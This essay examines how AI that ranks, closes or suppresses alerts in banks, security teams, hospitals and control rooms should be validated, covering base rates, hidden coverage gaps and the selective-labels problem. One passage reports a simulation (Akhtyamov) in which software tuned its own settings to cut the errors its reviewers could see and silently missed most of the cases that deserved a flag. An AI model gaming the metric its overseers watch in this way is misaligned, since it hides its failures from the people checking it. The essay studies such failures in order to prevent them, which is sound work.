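# Validation and monitoring requirements for AI that dismisses or suppresses alerts

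## Alerts, false alarms and the reasons to automate their removal

An alert is a signal from a detection system that something may need a person's attention, such as a run of cash deposits that fits a money-laundering pattern, a login from an unlikely country, or a patient's falling blood oxygen. Banks, computer security teams, hospitals and plant operators all run systems that raise large numbers of alerts, most of which turn out to need no action. People used to sort these alerts by hand, but many organisations now give part of the sorting to AI, often a machine-learning model that scores each alert by how likely it is to matter.

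An organisation can use the AI's scores to rank the queue, so that reviewers see the alerts most likely to be real first but still have access to all of them. Alternatively, it can let the AI remove alerts, either by closing them without human review or by suppressing them so that they never appear. Removal saves reviewers the work of opening those alerts, but it leaves nobody in a position to notice when the AI is wrong about one. The argument for accepting this risk is that there are many alerts and few of them are real.

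### From detection to decision

In a bank, the process starts after the money has moved. As the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* describes it, software compares clients' transactions with rules, for example one that raises an alert whenever a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. An analyst then looks for a plausible explanation. If the analyst cannot reasonably exclude money laundering or terrorist financing, the bank must file a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which adds its own information and passes suspicious cases to law enforcement. A person takes part in every decision to file, but some banks' models can close an alert before any analyst opens it.

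A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Many of its alerts come from detection rules, which *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes as standing queries. Software checks every log record (a program starting, a user logging on) against a pattern and puts an alert in an analyst's queue when the record matches. First-tier analysts sort the alerts and second-tier analysts investigate those that look serious, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

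*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs one such case from the logs of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines. The attack set off 1,101 alerts before an analyst recognised it at 07:11 and cut the server off. More than 16,000 other alerts arrived the same day.

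At a hospital bedside, the detector is a monitor with limits for heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. When a reading crosses a limit, the monitor sounds an alarm, a nurse or doctor responds, and any treatment follows a doctor's decision or standing orders. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) defines an alarm as actionable if staff respond within a set time with an intervention to counter the patient's deterioration. Checking on the patient and refitting a loose sensor do not count. An alarm can therefore be non-actionable even if the reading was accurate and a nurse came to the bed.

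### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 is real, and that a detector catches 99% of real events and misfires on 1% of the others. Out of a million events, 100 are real and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes 9,999 more. That gives 10,098 alerts, of which 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

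$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.0001\times 0.99}{0.0001\times 0.99+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.0098$$

Improving the detector so that it catches every real event barely raises the share of alerts that are real, to 100 in 10,099. Harmless events are so numerous that this share depends almost entirely on how often they trigger false alarms.

People tend to overlook this when they judge such problems by intuition, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is how common real events are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the fallacy with these same numbers for a medical test, then applies the reasoning to computer security. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion record and wrongly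 flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

A false positive is an alert that deserves no action, and a false negative is a real event that the system fails to flag. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real events that the system catches. In the worked example, precision is about 1% and recall is 99%. When real events are rare, a detector with high recall usually has very low precision.

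Measurements from working systems support this, and base rates differ a good deal between fields. At the Illinois centre, Yang and colleagues counted an average of about 134,000 network alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. Of the 14.4 million alerts in the second period, 1,114 (about 0.01%) came from successful attacks. Nearly all of those came from the database break-in described above, so the percentage is based on three attacks at a single research facility with an unusually open network. I would be wary of applying it to a bank or a government department.

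"False" also covers several things. Yang and colleagues traced 49% of the alerts to benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched something that had a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own security scans. Another 27% were attacks that failed. They could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%, which may include successful attacks that the team missed. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) likewise attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. This matters for any AI that learns to remove alerts, because a benign trigger and a real attack can look identical in the log, and telling them apart often requires knowledge about the organisation that the log does not contain.

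Klopfenstein and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports about 122 alarms per bed per day in ordinary intensive-care units, or one every 12 minutes. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. The Dutch Banking Association says that rule-based monitoring at banks typically has low precision.

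### The cost of leaving every alert in the queue

Analysts often do not review every alert. After the Illinois centre began blocking some attackers automatically, about 13,764 alerts a day still remained for a team of nine. At one minute each, that is more than 25 hours of work per person per day. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules and skimming by severity among the ways teams cope with such volumes. Some alerts therefore go unread with or without automated removal, and a tested AI may choose which ones better than an overloaded analyst does.

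Alert fatigue is the gradual weakening of people's response to alarms that keep proving false. Axelsson believed, but offered no data to show, that security staff would learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real. Some evidence comes from hospitals. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 articles and found reports of slower responses, of nurses silencing or ignoring alarms, and of deaths after nurses failed to respond to low-heart-rate alarms. Much of this evidence is nurses' own accounts of their work, and the reviewers did not screen the studies for quality. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is unknown whether reducing false alarms would cure the fatigue.

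Evidence from a controlled experiment is more mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked volunteers, recruited largely through university computing courses and mailing lists, to judge simulated login alarms. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer and escalated many more harmless cases, with a median precision of 33% against 80%, but did not miss significantly more real alarms. Sessions lasted about an hour, so the experiment could hardly detect the effect of months on the job, and 86% is a low false-alarm rate for a security centre. They cite earlier work by Sawyer and Hancock on phishing emails, in which detection did fall at a false-alarm rate of 99%.

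Reviewers also miss things when they are fresh. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product for Microsoft, with professional security analysts sorting queues of just 25 reported emails. Analysts working without AI found 79% of the malicious emails. Bono calculated that if the AI closed every email it judged harmless and analysts saw only the rest, the share found would rise to 88%, and analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of the speed gain to analysts no longer reviewing the emails that the AI had judged harmless, which is the strongest commercial argument for removal.

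Those results assume an AI that makes no mistakes, as was true on the trial's 93 test emails. When Bono simulated an AI that caught only 80% of malicious emails, recall for AI and analysts together was 70%, against 79% for analysts alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with around fifty people in each group, a real loss could easily go undetected. A loss is to be expected, because analysts cannot find emails the AI has removed. If they see only 80% of the malicious emails and find 88% of those, they find 70% overall.

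### An example bank

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts a year, of which 2,000 deserve a report to the authorities. An AI scores every alert and removes, without human review, those that score below a removal threshold set by the bank. Of the 60,000 alerts that score below the threshold, there are 60 for which a competent full investigation would have led to a report.

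| | Deserve a report | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the AI | 60 | 59,940 | 60,000 |
| Left for analysts | 1,940 | 38,060 | 40,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

For a system that removes alerts, recall is the share of alerts deserving action that still reach a human. Here it is 1,940 out of 2,000, or 97%. The miss rate among removed alerts is the share removed wrongly, here 60 out of 60,000, or 0.1%. Precision in the analysts' queue rises from 2% to almost 5%. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue further but usually lower recall. None of these figures covers laundering that never raised an alert, just as a count of alerts at the Illinois centre would not include the break-in itself.

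On these numbers, the bank may well find more of the cases that deserve a report with the AI than without it. Suppose its analysts, facing the full queue, would recognise 79% of those cases, as the unaided analysts did in Bono's trial. They would find 1,580. The 79% is only a placeholder, because it comes from phishing emails. With the AI in place, the analysts would need to recognise about 81% of the 1,940 cases that reach them to find as many, and they would have two and a half times as long to spend on each alert.

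The miss rate is the figure most likely to mislead. If only 0.1% of the bank's removals are wrong, it still loses 3% of its reportable cases. If the bank removed 60,000 alerts at random, it would lose about 1,200 of those cases, and 98% of its removals would still be correct. The effect is more extreme when events are rarer. If the Illinois centre had closed all 14.4 million of its alerts unread, fewer than one in 10,000 closures would have been wrong, but recall would have been zero. Similarly, Axelsson noticed that when intrusions are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector.

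Recall also has weaknesses. It counts every missed case equally, however serious, and it is much harder to measure. The example assumes that 60 removals were wrong, but a real bank would have to investigate removed alerts to find the number, which is the work that removing them was meant to avoid.

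## How ranking, closing and suppressing alerts differ

The example bank's AI scores every alert, and 60 of the low scores are wrong. Those 60 investigations start late if the bank uses the scores to order its queue, and never start if it uses them to remove alerts. The model and its errors are the same in both cases, so how much checking the model needs also depends on how the bank uses its scores.

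### Three questions to ask about an alert

A system can use a score to rank, close or suppress alerts. These uses differ in whether a person will still see the alert, whether a record of it survives, and whether someone can reverse the AI's action before it does harm.

Ranking orders alerts by estimated importance but keeps all of them in the human queue. A score that is too low delays the case, and an analyst corrects the mistake by reaching the alert and opening it. The harm from delay varies by field. Another day may do little harm in a bank's money-laundering review, but a patient with a collapsed lung may need treatment sooner than that.

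When an AI closes an alert, it marks the alert as needing no action, and no human reviews it unless someone audits it later. Because the detector has already raised the alert, the organisation can keep its date, its score and the events behind it. An auditor can then fully investigate a sample of closed alerts and reopen any that the AI got wrong.

Suppression prevents an alert from being raised or shown. When other software hides an alert that the detector has raised, a log may list it. If the detector never raises the alert, there is no list to sample from, but a team could run an unsuppressed version of the detector over the raw data (such as bank transactions or computer logs) if the organisation still has it. This is more work than sampling closed alerts.

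| | Does a person see the alert? | Does a record survive? | Can someone reverse the action in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Yes, but late if the score is too low | Yes | Usually, by opening the alert |
| Closing | No | Yes, if the organisation keeps it | Only if someone samples or reopens the alert |
| Suppression | No | Sometimes a log of hidden alerts, sometimes only raw data | Rarely, since nobody knows there is anything to reverse |

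### A legal line, and a banking practice on the other side of it

The clearest legal statement of the difference is a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR 892.2080, on radiology software that analyses scans and notifies clinicians of urgent ones. In the text that FindLaw reprints, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It works alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases".

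The rule requires evidence suited to a device whose errors cause delay. The maker must show effective triage, and the rule gives a shorter time to review for prioritised images as an example. The test data must contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients with associated diseases, to estimate performance for each group. The labelling must report diagnostic accuracy and describe situations in which the device may fail. Time to review is a reasonable main measure when every scan is eventually read, but it would be almost useless for evaluating software that stopped some scans from being read.

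Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a cleared product, shows why that condition matters. It flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Scans without a flag go to routine review, according to the FDA summary reprinted by Innolitics. In the company's test on 954 X-rays, the software flagged 88.9% of those that showed a collapsed lung, so it missed about 11 in every 100. Under the rule, a radiologist still reads those 11, perhaps a little later because the flagged scans go first. If a hospital used the same output to clear unflagged scans, no radiologist would read those 11. Some devices do clear scans, but on different evidence.

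The Dutch Banking Association describes a "noise reduction" model that is used to close alerts automatically. A bank trains the model on alerts that its rules generated and its analysts have reviewed. The model estimates the probability that each new alert is a true hit, and the system closes every alert that falls below a threshold. The Association tells banks to decide how much missed suspicious behaviour they will accept. It also tells them to demonstrate that the underlying risk is still under control after the closures, using the same analyses as they would without a model.

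Each closure is justified statistically, since alerts that score this low rarely warrant a report, but nobody has established that any particular one is harmless.

The Association also calls this a "triage" model, but the FDA uses that word for software that must leave every case in the queue. A buyer who knew the term from radiology would misunderstand what the bank's software does.

Banks can also use a model to generate alerts in the first place. The Association describes models that score every client in their scope and raise an alert only for scores above a threshold, so there are no earlier alerts to close. Any detector raises no alert for most of what it examines, so an alert counts as suppressed only if another detector would have raised it. When a bank replaces its old rules with a model, the change suppresses an alert wherever the rules would have flagged a client and the model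 does not, even though no part of the new system is described as suppressing alerts.

### The vocabulary of control rooms

Nuclear plant designers dealt with this problem long before machine learning, because one disturbance can set off more alarms than operators can read. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control rooms against its NUREG-0700 guidelines, which distinguish three ways of handling less important alarms. Filtering eliminates them, so operators cannot retrieve them. Suppression hides them but lets operators call them up on request. Dynamic priority coding keeps all alarms visible and sorts them into priority groups according to current plant conditions.

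Priority coding is a form of ranking. The NRC's other two categories both count as suppression as defined above, but operators can retrieve the alerts in only one of them. The NRC warns that other authors use "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably.

Each method has drawbacks. Priority coding leaves operators to pick out the important alarms by eye from a crowded display. Suppression clears the display, but operators must then retrieve the information they need. Filtering removes the distraction entirely, but it may discard information that operators use for other purposes, and the designer must be certain that it works in all plant conditions.

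The NRC therefore restricts filtering to alarms that can be shown to have no current operational significance. Its example is a low-pressure alarm from a pump whose fluid system is out of service. Operators should still be able to retrieve alarms that are only redundant or less important. If one event always sets off a series of others, the system may hide the alarms for the later events, but operators must know that it has done so. The plant should also keep an alarm log.

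The evidence for these design guidelines is thinner than their detail suggests. NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems*, the 2000 report that sets out their technical basis, concluded that newer research had strengthened the case for access to suppressed alarms. One of the main studies behind it used six two-person crews of professional operators, and each crew completed 16 simulated trials. The guidelines justify the limit on filtering partly by research showing that operators prefer to have the information available, but this preference does not show that they would catch more faults with it. The definitions are nearly the same in the 2000 report and the 2020 edition of the guidelines. The summary by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) in the current edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, mentions no change to the alarm section beyond general edits for readability.

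Even if operators can retrieve an alarm, they may never see it. The NRC therefore advises that a system that mutes visual signals during a busy period should present them again once operators have dealt with the more important alarms, so that staff do not have to remember to ask for them. Muting a signal and then returning it automatically only delays it.

Other process industries also distinguish these actions by whether a person or the system makes the decision. In the definitions collected by the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, an operator "shelves" a nuisance alarm, and it stays off the list until someone unshelves it. The system "suppresses" an alarm when its logic determines that the alarm should not occur, even though the triggering condition is present.

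| Term | Used by | What happens to the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | FDA rule | It stays in the queue, and urgent cases get a flag |
| Triage, noise reduction | Dutch Banking Association | The system closes it below a threshold |
| Suppression | NRC | The system hides it, and operators can retrieve it |
| Filtering | NRC | The system eliminates it |
| Suppression | Dhananjeyan and Kumaran | An edited detection rule never raises it |

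### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose the example bank only ranks its alerts, but its analysts can review just 40,000 of the 100,000 that arrive each year. They open the highest-scoring alerts first, so low-scoring alerts are never opened because new ones with higher scores keep moving ahead of them. At the end of the year, about 60,000 alerts remain unopened. They contain much the same 60 reportable cases that the bank would have missed by closing every alert below its threshold.

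Ranking an alert too low to be read has the same effect on review as closing it. It may be harder to check than an explicit closure, because nobody chose the cut-off. The cut-off depends on staffing and workload, so an alert that analysts would open on a quiet day goes unread on a busy one, and the cut-off rises whenever an analyst leaves. However, the low-ranked alerts stay open, so the bank's analysts can work further down the list when they have a slack week.

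Ranking is still better than picking alerts at random. Without scores, the analysts would have to choose their 40,000 alerts at random and would miss about 1,200 reportable cases instead of 60, the same loss as from random removal. Because there are too few analysts, 60,000 alerts go unreviewed either way. The AI determines which ones, and the bank needs evidence that it does this well.

Bulk approval raises a similar problem. If the approver has no realistic chance of spotting an error, the AI is closing the alerts, even if the approver is diligent and doesn't trust automated advice too much. Suppose the AI recommends closing 60,000 alerts a year and an analyst approves them in batches of 500. That takes 120 clicks, and even spending one second on each alert would take less than 17 hours. Because on average only one closure in 1,000 is wrong, an analyst who approved everything unread would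 still look accurate. Better signs of real review are whether the analyst opens the underlying transactions, how long they spend on them, and how often they overrule the AI, including on wrong closures the bank has planted as a test.

Grouping duplicates usually leaves human review intact. An analyst who saw the 1,101 alerts from the Illinois break-in as a single case would have lost nothing. But software may put a different event into the group. The NRC addresses a similar problem in its advice on shared alarms, where a single "pump trouble" signal can stand for several faults. It advises against combining conditions that differ in importance, and says operators should be able to see which fault set off the alarm. If another fault occurs before the first has cleared, the alarm should start flashing again. The same advice suits grouped security alerts. If a second attacker's scan joins a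 group that an analyst has already dismissed, and the group does not reopen, the software has removed that alert.

A system may also hold an alert until more evidence arrives. The NRC recommends short delays to screen out momentary signals from noisy instruments, but accepts that they can make information less timely. If the condition persists, the alarm sounds late, which is the sort of error that ranking produces, and if it clears first, the alarm never sounds, which is suppression. Suppression can be the main effect. At the Kenyan neonatal unit, where most alarms were very brief, a 30-second delay could have silenced 87% of them. That might be a great relief to the nurses, but the hospital would want to know whether any of the brief drops in oxygen had mattered. In a bank or a security centre, a held alert remains in the human queue only if it goes to a person by a fixed deadline, whether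 or not the extra evidence has arrived.

Some suppression involves no AI. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a rule that raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's Defender software kept triggering it, so in December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion for machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The rule now raises no alert when such an account deletes one of those tasks, whatever the reason. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reasonably call the edit proportionate, but it is permanent by default, and such exclusions tend to accumulate.

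A person made this decision, but only once, about a type of event, and without seeing the later events it would cover. The rule's version history records the exclusion but not the alerts it prevented. A team that has kept its logs could still recover those alerts. Rules of this type check each log record separately, so running the version from before the exclusion over the old logs would reproduce exactly the alerts that were blocked.

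The shortest delay in these examples left the least chance to correct a mistake. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system was designed to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber said it added this "action suppression" because of concerns about false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

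On the night of the crash, the wait started 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car travelled about 19 metres in that time, and a warning sounded only after the wait ended. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

The car's data recorded all of this, and the warning did reach a person. On the first two questions the delay looks no worse than a ranking error, and only the question about time shows that it had the same effect as removing the alert. The crash is weaker evidence about what the delay caused, because an immediate warning might not have saved the pedestrian. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but misjudged her path, and by the time it recognised an emergency, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. The operator had been looking down towards a phone until about a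 second before impact. A one-second delay would make no difference to a bank's money-laundering review, so "in time" has to be defined by the harm that the alert is meant to prevent.

### Should the effect or the label decide the requirements?

These cases suggest that requirements should depend on how a product affects human review, whatever it is called. This conclusion rests on a few premises, some better supported than others.

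Validation and monitoring exist mainly to limit the harm done by the AI's errors. They have other uses, such as settling who is responsible when something goes wrong, but a check that neither prevented nor revealed harmful errors would be hard to justify.

The argument also depends on the premise that the harm from an error varies with whether someone else can catch it in time. The X-ray software supports this, since its 11 missed cases in 100 get a radiologist's reading under one arrangement and none under another. Ranking can still be unsafe, because a late reading can kill a patient. A ranking tool in an urgent setting may therefore need stronger evidence than a closing tool whose mistakes the organisation has time to find and correct. The requirements should follow the answers to all three questions, especially the one about time.

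The last premise is that labels are a poor guide to those answers. "Triage" and "suppression" each cover at least two different treatments of an alert, as the table of terms shows. Even an accurate label can mislead, as with the overstretched bank, whose software does only rank alerts. The FDA seems to accept part of this point. In the Federal Register (2020), a commenter asked whether a new rule for image analysers, which point out suspicious areas in a scan, would cover software that suggests an order for a radiologist's worklist. The FDA considered what the software did and answered that it likely belonged under the triage rule.

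If all of this is right, a product sold as a ranking tool and one sold as an automatic closer should face the same requirements when they have the same effect on review and are used where errors do similar harm.

The most serious objection is that nobody can know the effect in advance, because it depends on how many analysts the customer employs and how they work. The maker does not control this, and a regulator cannot inspect it before the product goes on sale. The same software could be a ranking tool in one bank and a removal tool in another, or change from one to the other when two analysts resign. A stated intended use is at least fixed, and a maker can test against it.

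This is a good reason to keep the label for deciding what the maker must prove. The FDA's rule can use the label this way because its second condition keeps ordinary care as the default for every case. Where radiologists read every scan, a promise to leave the queue intact gives strong protection. Many security centres and some banks have no equivalent default, so there the same promise protects only the alerts that someone opens. The organisation using the software can count the alerts that nobody opened while action was still possible, and apply the requirements for removal to those. For the overstretched bank, that would be 60,000 alerts out of 100,000.

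The objection still partly holds, because the extra duties would fall on the teams with the fewest people. Some of those teams might stop ranking alerts and review them in order of arrival instead. The example bank would then lose more than half of its reportable cases and would not have to validate anything. To prevent this, the requirements would have to apply to any method that leaves alerts unread, including first come, first served. They would also have to be manageable for a small team, perhaps starting with a modest sample of the unopened alerts.

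## How wrongly removed alerts create gaps in coverage

The example bank loses 60 reportable cases a year, and the harm depends partly on which 60 they are. If they are a random mix of all the kinds of laundering the bank looks for, every kind of launderer still faces a high risk of detection. If they all involve one laundering method, people who use that method face a much lower risk than the bank's overall average.

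Suppose the method is to move money through accounts that students lend for a fee, and that 80 of the bank's 2,000 reportable cases a year involve it.

| | Real cases | Missed, if misses are scattered | Missed, if all are in one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student accounts | 80 | about 2 | 60 |
| All other methods | 1,920 | about 58 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 60 |

Overall recall is 97% and the miss rate among removed alerts is 0.1%, whether the misses are scattered or concentrated in student accounts. But recall for student accounts falls from about 97% when the misses are scattered to 25% when they are concentrated. The concentrated misses form a coverage gap, meaning a kind of threat, customer, patient or system for which real cases no longer reach a human. This gap is partial, since analysts still see 20 of the 80 student-account cases.

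Overall recall hides the gap because it is an average over all the kinds of case, weighted by how common each one is:

$$0.04\times 25\%+0.96\times 100\%=97\%$$

Student accounts make up only 4% of the cases, so the AI could remove all of those cases and overall recall would still be 96%, enough to meet a bank's target of 95%.

The two patterns also affect repeat offenders differently. Suppose a customer sets off three reportable alerts in a year. If each has an independent 3% chance of removal, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 37,000. If each has a 75% chance of removal, the chance of losing all three is 42%, and probably higher in practice, because a model that wrongly removes a customer's first alert is likely to remove similar ones later.

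Low recall for one group can be due to chance rather than a coverage gap. If 3% of cases are lost at random, a method with five cases a year has a 14% chance of losing at least one, which would bring its recall down to 80% or less. A bank that divides its cases by enough methods, countries and branches will find some groups with low recall by chance, so testing recall by kind of threat takes a fair number of examples of each. But chance could not plausibly explain 60 losses out of 80, when it would produce only two or three.

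### Kinds of case that a model learns badly

A model that scores alerts usually learns from past alerts, which include few examples of rare kinds of case. The student accounts supply 4% of the bank's reportable cases but less than 0.1% of its alerts. Training typically reduces the total error over all examples, and getting these few right lowers that total only slightly.

The Dutch Banking Association says that models trained on labelled cases need many confirmed examples. It also warns that a single general model makes it hard to assess and steer the coverage of each laundering risk. Training a smaller model for each risk gives a bank more direct control, but it doesn't provide more examples of rare laundering methods.

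Some teams borrow training examples from related problems. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), which covers money laundering through insurance, found that training only on laundering cases gave the weakest results. Adding every claim the insurer had investigated, including suspected fraud, moved laundering claims nearer the top of the ranking. This should work when laundering and fraud look alike in the data, but it would help less with a laundering method that resembles neither known laundering nor fraud. The laundering labels were also uncertain, because they recorded investigators' conclusions after limited inquiries, and public court records showed no laundering prosecutions in any of the reported cases.

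More examples will not help if the model lacks the information to tell real cases from harmless ones. Suppose the bank removes alerts with less than a 0.5% chance of deserving a report. If the 80 student-account cases are among 8,000 alerts that the model cannot tell apart, the correct score for each alert is 1%, and a well-trained model leaves them in the queue. If they are among 40,000 such alerts, the correct score is 0.2%, and even a model that scores every alert correctly removes all 80. To close that gap, the bank would need a lower threshold or better information, such as what branch staff know about the customers.

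### Why retraining can repeat the error

Organisations often retrain their models on recent cases, but this is unlikely to correct the wrongful removal of alerts. Nobody investigates the alerts that an AI removes, so its errors are missing from the data used to train and test the next model.

This is an example of the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that people evaluate a new system on data collected under the decision system they want to improve. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, credit Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

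When the bank retrains, it can treat its closed alerts in two ways, and neither reveals the mistake. One is to record them as harmless. If the student-account cases are among 8,000 similar alerts, the records would then include only the 20 cases that analysts found, giving an apparent rate of 0.25% when the true rate is 1%. Because 0.25% is below the threshold, the new model may remove all 8,000, and the following year's records would contain no cases of this kind. Unlike the first model, which may have had too few examples, the new one would be wrong because it learned from incorrect records.

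Alternatively, the bank could leave closed alerts out of the training data. This avoids the false labels, but the new model has no examples from the part of the data where the old one went wrong. If the bank also measured recall on reviewed alerts alone, it would count 1,940 reportable cases, all of which reached an analyst, and conclude that recall was 100%.

Police or regulators might eventually tell a bank about a case it missed, but the bank cannot count on this. Banks rarely receive prompt feedback even on the cases they report, according to *AMLgentex* (2025), which simulates flawed laundering data for researchers.

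Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated what can happen when a system adapts to the errors its operators can see. The software checked alerts about customers whose names matched watchlists or bad press, and either flagged or cleared each one. Analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases, so they saw every false alarm but few of the misses. Partway through, the rules for what deserved a flag changed, and the software began to flag too much. It could then edit its own settings and kept any edit that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases.

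In 49 of the 90 runs, the software ended up missing more than 10% of the cases that deserved a flag. In one group of runs, it missed 80% on average, though its false-alarm rate matched the correct rule's. It had reduced false alarms by flagging fewer cases of every kind. A version that first tested each edit on correctly labeled past cases missed about 2% in the same group.

The data were synthetic, and the software tried edits at random, so these percentages do not predict what a real AI would do. The safer version also benefited from correct labels, which Akhtyamov could generate by applying a known rule to old cases. A bank could not do the same, because no such rule exists for deciding whether a payment is laundering.

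Selective labels can cause errors as well as hide them. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models learned from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test, and predicted which of them would then need a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a patient with the outcome above a patient without it, and guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on patients who had the test, but between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing, when predicting serious heart events within 30 days in untested patients.

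Schubert and colleagues propose that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with a higher risk of disease. A model given only ECGs learns this pattern, which does not hold for untested patients.

Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since some heart events are unrelated to a missed diagnosis. But models trained on types of heart attack that show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 on untested patients, so the change of outcome cannot easily explain the whole result. A bank could see the same reversal if its analysts opened low-scoring alerts only after a tip from a branch. The reversal is less likely if analysts choose which alerts to open by score alone.

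### Blind spots shared by several controls

A second control helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Suppose the bank adds another check that also misses 75% of the student-account cases. If the two checks' errors are independent, about 56% of the cases will get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing, although an auditor would count two controls.

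Controls often share a source. If analysts routinely dismissed a certain kind of alert, a noise-reduction model trained on their decisions will learn to dismiss it, and a second model trained on the same records probably will too.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model solved maths problems and a second model checked its answers without access to the solutions. When the checker rejected an answer, a stronger model's correction replaced it and was used to train the small model. Wrong answers that the checker accepted went to users and never entered the training data. Judged by the checker, about 3% of delivered answers were wrong throughout the experiment, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

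That result comes from one training run on fairly old models. The retraining made the small model worse, but this does not happen in every system. The 3% figure is more instructive, because any organisation that measures its error rate with the same checker that made the decisions will miss the checker's own mistakes. Better checkers helped, but they also rejected correct answers. On harder problems, one of them cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. In an alert queue, a checker like that would send much of the work back to people.

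Rajput and colleagues also argue that models with similar training accept the same wrong answers as correct. This is plausible, but they mainly measured how capable the models were, not how closely related they were.

### Weak signals that matter in combination

Some alerts can reasonably be removed when viewed alone but not when viewed as part of a series. The Dutch Banking Association gives the example of a customer who makes repeated cash deposits and then sends money to high-risk countries. The deposits and transfers are more suspicious together than separately.

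A little arithmetic shows how removal can lose such a case. Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 is a launderer, and that each of three signals is four times as common among launderers as among other customers. If the signals are otherwise independent, each one multiplies the odds by four:

| Signals seen together | Odds of laundering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| Two | 16 to 999 | 1.6% |
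| Three | 64 to 999 | 6.0% |

With a removal threshold of 0.5%, a model that scores each signal separately removes all three signals. A model that scores them together puts the customer at 6%, three times the bank's average of 2%. The bank can avoid losing the signals by giving the model access to earlier closed alerts. If those alerts were suppressed instead, the bank may have no record of them to combine.

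*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports feedback from a team of three analysts who tested a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds, during a one-month deployment. The analysts said that accounts with suspicious behaviour but only small payments often showed harmful activity within a few weeks, so they preferred to watch such accounts for a while instead of dismissing the alerts. Their feedback did not include a count of how many of these accounts later showed harmful activity.

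Adversaries who learn what an organisation ignores can move their activity into that gap. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in the 2024 TD Bank case describes one launderer who did this after trying many banks.

### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

Once a gap exists, someone has to notice and close it. The best long-term evidence on whether people do this comes from SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules that includes the rule about deleted Windows tasks. People write its rules, and no AI decides what they leave out.

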